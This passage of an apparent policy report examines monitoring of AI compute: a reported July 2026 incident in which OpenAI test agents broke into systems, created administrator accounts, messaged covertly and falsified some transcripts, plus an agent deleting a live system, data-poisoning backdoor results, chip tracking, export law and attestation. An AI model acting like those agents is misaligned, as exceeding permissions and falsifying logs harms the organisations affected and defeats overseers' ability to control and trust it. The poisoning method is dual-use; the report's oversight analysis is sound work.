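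Whether this counts as a rogue deployment depends on which part of the agent is considered. An agent consists of a model, which runs on GPUs, and the programs that the model operates, which run mostly on ordinary servers. In July, the programs entered systems they had no permission to enter. In its account, OpenAI mentions no stolen weights and no extra copy of a model started by an agent on its own. A compute account covering only the GPUs would have been accurate but almost useless, because it would probably have shown approved models doing an approved test.

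When OpenAI cleaned up on 20 July, it shut down six groups of programs that agents had started on the cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A trustworthy inventory of what was running, including on the ordinary servers, could have shown the programs as soon as they appeared. It would not have shown the messages between agents, which passed through a server the agents were allowed to use.

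An independent record would also have helped because the agents' own transcripts were not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both findings could be right, since the two reviews did not cover the same material. Even so, a security team would prefer a record that a suspected agent cannot write to.

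More evidence might not have changed the outcome, however, since OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no action at the time |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to the security test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
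| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity, at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, after the first three warnings. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, and every agent action that OpenAI's timeline lists for that day happened during those hours. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to recognise what was happening and stop the test.

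Outsiders also have some chance of noticing a model that is out of control. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. The month before, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) had listed 12 outward signs of such a model, based partly on interviews with 14 experts. It rates unexpected connections, or a system copying itself across infrastructure, as valuable evidence that is hard to collect from outside but much easier to collect with a regulator's access to data. The interviewees had most confidence in traffic to the few companies that provide inference for advanced models. Monitoring this traffic would miss a rogue deployment inside one of those companies, because a model that runs on its developer's own chips does not have to contact a provider.

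An AI system can also do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They think the agent was working as designed. If so, the incident involved neither a rogue deployment nor diverted compute, and even a perfect record of the agent's compute use would not have revealed a problem.

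It isn't clear how often compute is subverted in any of these ways. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by models. That number can't be used as a count of subverted compute, because it might include models that cheated on an exercise as well as models that took over a server.

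### Model backdoors and hardware backdoors

A model backdoor is part of the model's weights, so it is copied with the model and works on any chip that runs it. A hardware backdoor stays with the machine and can affect every model and customer that uses it. Deleting a compromised model therefore removes only a model backdoor, and moving the model to clean chips avoids only a hardware backdoor.

Different people can plant model backdoors and hardware backdoors. Ruiloba Portilla lists three routes for a model backdoor: poisoning the training data, altering the weights directly, and interfering when a cluster combines results from many chips. The last two require access to the training run, but data poisoning may not, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting a hardware backdoor requires access to the chip's design, manufacture,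 delivery or firmware, so those able to do it are mostly suppliers, states, and people who have broken into a supplier.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. The backdoor counted as working if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

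In this experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents did not work reliably. The number needed stayed about the same across model sizes, whereas many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The result may not hold for much larger models, or for backdoors that do something more complicated than produce nonsense.

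For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The formula for training compute gives 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²², operations for the whole run. At 40% utilisation, that is about 14,000 chip-hours on H100-class chips. The poisoned documents account for about 80 chip-seconds of this, and they add no time if they replace clean text of the same length, so no power meter or compute account could detect them.

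A commitment to the training data would expose any later poisoning. But if the developer collected web pages that were already poisoned, the committed data would include them. The claim that the model was trained on exactly this data would then be true, but the model would still have the backdoor. The commitment would still preserve the evidence, so investigators who later discovered the trigger could search for its source.

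A hardware backdoor in the part of a chip that measures software or signs statements could make the chip attest to firmware it isn't running or report less work than it did. All evidence that depends on that chip then becomes doubtful, including evidence about jobs that nobody has tampered with. Such a backdoor is hard to find in a finished chip, so a verifier may want measurements from a different supplier's device.

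Attackers can influence a model by compromising the infrastructure it runs on, even without a backdoor built in at the factory. In October 2026, NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium, a firmware and hardware security company, on a demonstration of this. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as showing that compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. Doing this to a working datacentre would be tampering with a workload, even if the model's files and the developer's code remained unchanged. A chip-hour account would probably look normal, since the right job would be running on the right chips. If the attacker had changed the firmware, a signed report of what each device had loaded could reveal it, unless the attacker also controlled the component that produced the report.

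## Monitoring and reporting in use today

As of December 2026, most monitoring of AI compute relies on tools that companies built to control costs and keep machines running. Governments have started to use some of these tools for export control, where the main question is which country a chip is in. A regulator that wants to know what a chip computed still has to rely almost entirely on the company's own account.

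### Records inside the company

A company usually keeps the most detailed record of its own compute use. For each job, the scheduler can log who submitted it, how many GPUs it reserved, when it started and stopped, and whether it failed. The scheduler Slurm can also group jobs by account, which normally represents a team or project, and add up the GPU-hours for each account.

Companies label their compute jobs mainly because compute is expensive. A developer that charges for access to a model must separate inference for customers from training and research to know what serving the model costs. These categories are close to the ones a regulator would want. But the person submitting a job normally chooses its label, and a finance department has little reason to question it while the totals stay within budget.

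Cost records reveal overspending more reliably than theft of spare capacity. The 500 chips diverted for a month in the earlier example used 360,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $720,000, and a manager who saw that charge on a project's budget would probably question it. But if the chips would otherwise have been idle and the job never went through the scheduler, no project would be charged. A company that owned the chips would pay only for the extra electricity, at most about $20,000 assuming 700 watts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

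Telemetry, meaning a GPU's reports of its power, temperature and utilisation, can fill part of this gap. Engineers already collect it because one overheating chip can slow a job running on thousands of chips. A security team could also use it to look for GPUs that were busy when no job was assigned to them, though it is unclear how many developers do this routinely. An intruder who controls the server could still alter the readings.

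Developers publish little that would let an outsider judge this monitoring. None of the warnings in OpenAI's timeline of the July 2026 break-ins was about unexplained chip time, so even the best-documented incident provides almost no evidence of whether OpenAI would notice someone taking 500 of its chips.

### What cloud providers know about their customers

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider keeps its own records, which the developer can't edit. The provider knows who pays, which machines were booked and for how long, and how much data went in and out, but it normally doesn't know what the data meant. If the developer rents bare servers and runs its own scheduler, the provider's record might show only "250 servers for 30 days", whether the developer used them for one training run or ten thousand small jobs.

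Even so crude a record can settle some questions. If those 250 servers hold 2,000 H100-class chips, the most they could compute in 30 days is:

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.592 million ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, even at an impossible 100% utilisation. The bill therefore shows that the customer didn't cross the threshold on these machines in that month, but it doesn't cover other months or other providers.

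Checking who a customer is can be harder than counting its servers. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how smugglers often import GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, relabel them and send them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Cloud providers face a similar problem when a newly registered company wants to rent a cluster. The company's papers may be in order, but the provider may still be unable to tell from them who will use the chips. The customer may also rent the capacity out again. If someone steals a genuine customer's password, as in the thefts Sysdig documented, the provider's records show the victim's name.

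These checks also take up honest customers' time. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He says that customers there who had already passed screening and background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", but would accept it if it gets products to the right people.

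When a developer owns its datacentre, the chip maker is the most obvious outsider with technical visibility into the machines. NVIDIA has recently started to use that visibility.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a free NVIDIA service that monitors datacentre GPUs. NVIDIA announced it in 2025 as an "opt-in", "customer-installed" service for keeping GPUs working and saving energy. In the same announcement, the company said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026.

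The customer first installs an agent, here meaning a small monitoring program and not an AI system, on each server that contains GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the agent can read the machine's state but can't change its configuration. NVIDIA has published the source code so that customers can see what the agent does.

The agent first sends a description of the machine. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each GPU's serial number, unique identifier, and driver and firmware versions, along with the server's name, private and public IP addresses, disks, and last start time. The agent then sends recurring measurements, including how fast the GPU is running, how much of its memory is in use, and whether heat or a power limit has slowed it down. It also reports memory errors, which help to predict when a chip will fail. NVIDIA states that the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data,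 so the service should not receive the customer's model, code or training data.

All of this goes to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Its dashboard groups the customer's machines by location and shows warnings about faults, and the customer can also download reports. NVIDIA gathers anonymous data about faults across all customers and plans to use it to predict failures.

A separate integrity check runs daily or on demand. The agent obtains measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. The agent sends the signed measurements to a separate NVIDIA attestation service, which compares them with the values NVIDIA recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. The result appears on the customer's dashboard.

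The integrity check covers only the two newest generations of GPU, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but does not attest them. This is a problem for export control because vendors have openly sold H100s at a market in Shenzhen, according to a New York Times report cited by Transformer.

NVIDIA also moved towards making the service mandatory in November 2026. Early in the month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* carried a report that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The service would let these providers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by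 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

By then the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is enough to fill about one and a third of the largest sites in NVIDIA's reference design, but it is under 3% of the datacentre GPUs that NVIDIA is estimated to have shipped in 2023. The new requirement will raise the number, but the announcement doesn't extend it to providers in the United States or to the large general-purpose American clouds.

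At least on newer chips, Fleet Intelligence gives better evidence of a chip's identity and loaded firmware than of how busy the chip was. NVIDIA describes signatures for the integrity check but not for the utilisation readings, and the agent that sends those readings runs on a server the customer controls. An auditor who distrusts the customer should therefore give the utilisation readings less weight. The service also cannot establish who a job ran for or whether it was a training job.

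The cloud provider installs the agent, NVIDIA runs the service, and BIS sees the evidence when it carries out an audit. NVIDIA's announcement does not describe a direct feed to BIS. NVIDIA would thus be helping to police its own customers, which is a conflict of interest even if its engineers do the work honestly.

A developer could get more from the service than BIS does, because its security team knows which chips should be idle and which firmware it approved. Unexpected activity or unapproved firmware would be a useful lead. NVIDIA suggests setting alerts for low utilisation because idle GPUs waste money. A team looking for diverted compute would want alerts for GPUs that are busy when they should be idle.

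### Checking location by signal delay

It is easier to measure where a chip is than what it is computing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from communication delays. Delays can indicate distance because no signal can travel faster than light.

In the location check Grunewald describes in Transformer's article, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to a chip. The chip sends back a reply that cryptographically proves its identity, and the server times the exchange. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 1,200 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is more than 1,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds. The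 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, but the chip could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Sumatra. Delaying the reply wouldn't help a smuggler, because it would only make the chip appear farther away.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. At best, the method can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres), a distance that a signal in fibre covers in a third of a millisecond, there and back. It therefore can't distinguish a datacentre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia, or show that a chip is still in the same building.

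*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early IAPS paper on the subject, describes signal delay as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export control and harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to get through a datacentre's walls. Setting up the landmark servers would be cheap by industry standards. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that 100 to 500 would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary Google Cloud servers.

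The most thorough assessment of the method's value comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers behind the assessment. They compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. Inventory software did not meet the security criterion. Fleet Intelligence shares many features with inventory software, so its value for locating chips probably depends on how well NVIDIA has implemented the delay check.

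The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. But these results depend on the simulations' assumptions, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. Known cases provide only a minimum, and Feldgoise compares the rest to the part of an iceberg below the water. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number that Fleet Intelligence covers.

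Feldgoise thinks the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though how much they would deter is "unknowable". CSET does not present them as a way to stop smuggling. A chip that does not respond might be in China, but it might also be broken or switched off, so someone has to follow up. This is one reason CSET wants physical inspections to supplement the checks.

Opponents worry more about trust than about precision. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips after Congress began considering tracking them, and that critics expect foreign customers to turn to suppliers such as Huawei. A delay check doesn't need a kill switch or secret access to the chip, or expose the data the chip is processing, but this may not reassure a foreign government that has to take the chip maker's word for it.

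Even a perfect location check would leave a large gap in export controls. A Chinese company can rent a GPU that never leaves Malaysia and use it over the internet. The chip would pass every location check while doing the work the controls were meant to prevent.

### What the law requires

In November 2026 the Commerce Department made a rule to close this gap. It is one of three sets of duties now in force that bear directly on AI compute or its internal use. Others are before Congress. They differ greatly in whether the government would get a measurement or only a statement from the company:

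| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What the government gets | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | The provider's estimate of training compute, and documents on request | Company's statement |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Company's statement |
| Commerce Department's remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Licence applications and exporters' reports, based on checks of customers | Company's statement |
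| Chip Security Act | Reportedly in the annual defence bill, not yet law | Evidence of where exported chips are | Measurement, inspection or company's statement, depending on the method chosen |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Direct access, details unsettled |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the 10²⁵ threshold has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission and, among other duties, assess risks, report serious incidents, and ensure cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

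The Commission's guidelines give two ways to estimate the compute. A provider can multiply the number of chips by their running time, maximum speed and utilisation, or it can calculate the operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The provider supplies the numbers in both cases, and small differences in them can matter near the threshold. If the 10,000-chip datacentre in the earlier example spent a month on a single training run, it would cross the threshold at 40% utilisation but fall just short at 38%.

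The Commission can demand documents, which might reveal an inconsistent estimate. It can also test a model's capabilities itself, with access that may extend to the source code. But the Act doesn't require any meter or sensor in the datacentre, so if a provider concealed a whole training run, the Commission would have nothing to compare.

**SB 53.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. At 40% utilisation, the same 10,000 chips would need almost ten months to reach it. The heaviest duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

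These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. False statements about such risks can lead to fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, but the state collects no measurements of its own.

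For years the United States did not treat renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A datacentre abroad could therefore let a Chinese company remotely use chips that nobody could ship to it without a licence.

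Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a datacentre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. If a datacentre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence too. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

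"Significant" has a numerical definition. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as an aggregate "total processing performance" of more than 12,000,000. For a single chip, this measure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100-class chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 16,000 and the threshold corresponds to:

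12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

If 750 such chips ran for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the EU's threshold. The American rule, however, counts the capacity a customer can use rather than what the customer did with it. This makes it easier to enforce, since a datacentre operator knows how many chips it has rented to each customer. Datacentres linked to work as a unified whole count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several sites.

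Much depends on what the exporter and the datacentre know about the customer. The rule requires "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, but this still means checking documents. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Whether a licence is needed therefore depends on the purpose of the work, so a customer that wants to train a language model has a reason to claim that it is training a recommender. The published rule gives datacentres no technical test for distinguishing the two, and how well telemetry could do so is a separate question.

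The details could still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Datacentres that already served affected customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence. NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to authorise it by statute.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, is the bill most likely to turn location checks into a legal requirement. It would apply to advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

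The March text leaves open what the mechanism is. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, signal-delay checks and company attestations. An attestation here is a company's assurance, not a statement signed by a chip, so the government could receive a measurement or only a company's written assurance. Rehman, who has no legal training, also sensibly objects that the text calls the inspections "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

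The feasibility of signal-delay checks is less controversial than the industry's public position suggests. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. NVIDIA's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes Foster's account more believable.

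The Chip Security Act's prospects improved quickly in December. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for a group of chip bills. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other export bills, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The negotiators may have changed the March wording. If the one-year deadline survives, it would fit Avellar's view in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that several useful checks could be in place in about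 a year.

**Federal proposals on frontier AI.** Three broader proposals in Congress are much further from becoming law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

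The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators could question engineers and might notice a project missing from the company's reports. But their evidence about compute use would be only as reliable as the records they could inspect. If those records came from a scheduler database that the company's administrators can edit, evaluators would have better access than regulators have today but no independent measurement of compute use.

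### Where the rules miss internal use

Most of these rules apply once something leaves the company, such as when a chip goes abroad, a customer gets access or a model goes on sale. Compute subversion usually happens earlier or elsewhere. Neither the remote-access rule nor the Chip Security Act covers an American developer running its own unreleased model in its own American datacentre.

The EU AI Act partly covers models that are used only inside a company. The duty to notify can begin before a model's release, because it applies as soon as the provider knows that training will cross the threshold. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, adds that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes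 that are not essential to serving third parties and don't affect people's rights. The same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A provider and the Commission could therefore disagree about whether the duties apply to a very large model that only the provider's own staff and agents use.

SB 53 is clearer because it mentions internal use directly. It requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight inside the company. But the state learns about this risk through the developer's summaries of its own assessments.

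The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an employee diverted 500 chips for a month to train a private model, that would normally meet neither definition. The company would have to notice the loss from its own records, and could then decide whether to tell anyone.

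## Attestation and confidential computing

Nearly all of the records described so far pass through software that somebody at the company can change. Attestation partly solves this problem by having a chip sign a statement of the device's identity and the software it has loaded. A remote party can check this statement without trusting the machine's operator. Cloud companies already sell machines that can do this, but they designed the technology to protect customers' secrets, not to account for everything a datacentre does.

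### One processor and one GPU

Suppose a developer rents a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and wants to check the machine before sending it the weights of an unreleased model. The job will run in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. The server's operator controls the hypervisor and can normally use it to see what the virtual machines are doing.

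Attestation depends on secrets that the maker fuses into a chip during manufacturing. In NVIDIA's GPUs, the secret is a private signing key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host system ever has access to this key. Intel also fuses secrets into its processors, and the key that signs a report comes from them in several stages. Engineers call the hardware that holds such a key a root of trust, because every later check depends on it. The maker also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

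When the machine starts, it measures each piece of software before running it, which means computing the software's hash. It then adds the measurement to a register, a small store inside the chip, by hashing the old contents together with the new measurement:

new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next program)

If programs A, B and C load in turn, the final value depends on all three and on their order. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program that loads third can't erase the record that it loaded. A verifier who knows the correct hashes of A, B and C can calculate the expected final value. On Intel's system, one value covers the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and four registers can record what loads afterwards.

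The verifier now sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The signed report has to include this number, so the operator can't reuse a report made before the machine was compromised. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the processor, which produces a report containing the nonce and the measurements. A small protected program made by Intel, running outside the virtual machine, then signs the report. The GPU signs a separate report on its own firmware and settings. The virtual machine collects this second report through the driver, the program that lets an operating system control a GPU.

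Intel (2026) offers a service that handles both reports in one request. It checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, whose service checks, among other things, that:

- the signature is valid, and the certificate leads back to NVIDIA and is still in force
- the nonce matches
- the firmware measurements match the approved values that NVIDIA holds for that version

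One request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the response gives an overall pass or fail as well as details for each GPU. If everything passes, the developer releases the key that decrypts its model. This usually happens once, when the machine starts, so it doesn't slow down later requests.

A verifier needs to check the processor as well as the GPU. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS's hands-on test of Intel processors and H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, found that the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver that loaded it. A tampered driver could interfere with the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU, so the processor's attestation needs to cover the driver. Intel recommends checking both together for a similar reason.

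The joint service did not yet work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tested it, so the testers linked the processor's and GPU's reports themselves. The virtual machine created a certificate for its network connections, and the processor's signed report included a hash of that certificate. The testers then requested the GPU's report over a connection that used the same certificate, which showed that the report came through the virtual machine they had just checked. They also found a bug in Intel's service, and they advise customers to compare the measurements themselves instead of relying on the service's result.

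### From one machine to a cluster

A server can contain several parts that load their own software. A network card, for example, may load firmware that the main processor doesn't measure. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes how the company checks servers with several roots of trust.

Google first writes a policy for each machine that lists every root of trust the machine should contain, along with its hardware identity, its firmware version, its position in the machine and the measurements it should report at each stage of startup. Google signs the policy and stores it on the machine, so that a verifier doesn't depend on a central database that might be unavailable. Each policy has a serial number that Google can revoke, which prevents anyone from reusing an old policy that allowed a faulty version of the software.

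Before it assigns work, the scheduler sends every root of trust in the machine a request for its measurements, with a nonce. The management computer on the server's board carries the messages but can't forge the signatures. If all the responses match the policy, the machine receives short-lived credentials to take part in jobs and use customers' data. If any response doesn't match, the machine gets no customer jobs and a repair system tries to reinstall its software. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software updates, not attacks.

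This design is useful to a security team because failing the check has a consequence. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that publishes standards in this area, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads.

Google's design would be less useful to an outside verifier, because Google writes the policies, runs the scheduler and acts on the results. A regulator would need its own list of machines and approved values, and would have to send its own nonces. A datacentre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, would have 1,250 servers to check. If each check took two seconds, checking them one at a time would take about 42 minutes, and checking many at once would take much less.

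False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than time. If one check in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason, the chance that all 1,250 servers pass is 0.999¹²⁵⁰, or about 29%, so about seven rounds in ten would produce at least one false alarm. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a single bad result can condemn hardware worth millions, and large AI clusters need almost every component working. Staff under pressure to keep a cluster running might start to overrule failed checks.

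Even 1,250 valid attestation reports wouldn't show that the servers and their parts belong together. A verifier must also be able to tie separate components into one trusted system, so that nobody can substitute a part or relay answers from somewhere else. In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, listed this among the problems the industry still has to solve.

### What confidential computing hides, and from whom

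Companies have long encrypted stored files and data sent over networks. But a program has to decrypt data to use it, and an administrator of the server can usually read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a hardware-protected area that the server's operator can't read or alter.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that stay inside the chip. The hypervisor still allocates the virtual machine's memory and processor time, but can read only encrypted data. The GPU has to be inside the protected area too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the driver and the GPU agree on a secret key at startup and use it to encrypt the data they exchange. The virtual machine puts the encrypted data in shared memory. The GPU copies it, checks that it hasn't been changed,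 and decrypts it internally. With a compatible processor, Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the link itself, which avoids the extra copying. Meanwhile, the GPU disables a common debugging connection and gives the server's management computer only basic health readings.

These measures hide code, weights, prompts and training data from the operator's staff, from other tenants, and from an intruder who has taken over the server's main operating system. Programs inside the protected area can still read this data, and so can anyone they send it to. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of a user who runs an AI agent in a protected area on a rented server. The agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude model, so Anthropic can read them but the server's operator can't. Similarly, if a developer lets an AI agent administer its confidential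 virtual machines from the inside, the encryption keeps out the datacentre's staff but doesn't restrain the agent.

The operator can still see when a job runs, how much data goes in and out, and how much electricity it uses. Gloria Z warns that someone may be able to identify users by comparing the timing of known requests with the traffic on a machine. The operator can also switch the machine off at any time.

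Confidential computing could help a regulator and a developer who distrust each other. They could agree on a program that checks the developer's model, attest that program, and let it read the weights without showing them to the regulator. But the secrecy also removes some evidence that a verifier might want to use to infer what a job is doing. In its full confidential mode, the GPU turns off its performance counters, which keep detailed tallies of the chip's activity, because somebody could use them to make that inference.

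### Many GPUs at once, and what it costs

Older papers often say that confidential computing can't protect a job that uses many GPUs, which was largely true until recently. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, the fully protected mode gives each virtual machine only one GPU. A separate mode supports eight GPUs but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink, but the software came later than the hardware, and NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 still described a mode with one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine.

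That limit no longer applies. NVIDIA now states that its B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. But NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software require every GPU in the server to be in confidential mode, and a job that uses several must put all of them in one virtual machine.

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area to a whole rack. The trade publication VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first system to encrypt all the links among a rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA has announced that Vera Rubin is moving into full production, but it is less clear whether customers can already use the rack-wide protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as supported, but a draft of its *Supported Platforms* for confidential containers includes no Rubin system. In June, Nertney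 and Gilson still described attesting a whole rack as a challenge.

A large training run wouldn't fit in one of these protected areas. A developer using 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 confidential virtual machines on Blackwell, or 139 racks of Vera Rubin, and would have to attest each one and protect the traffic between them.

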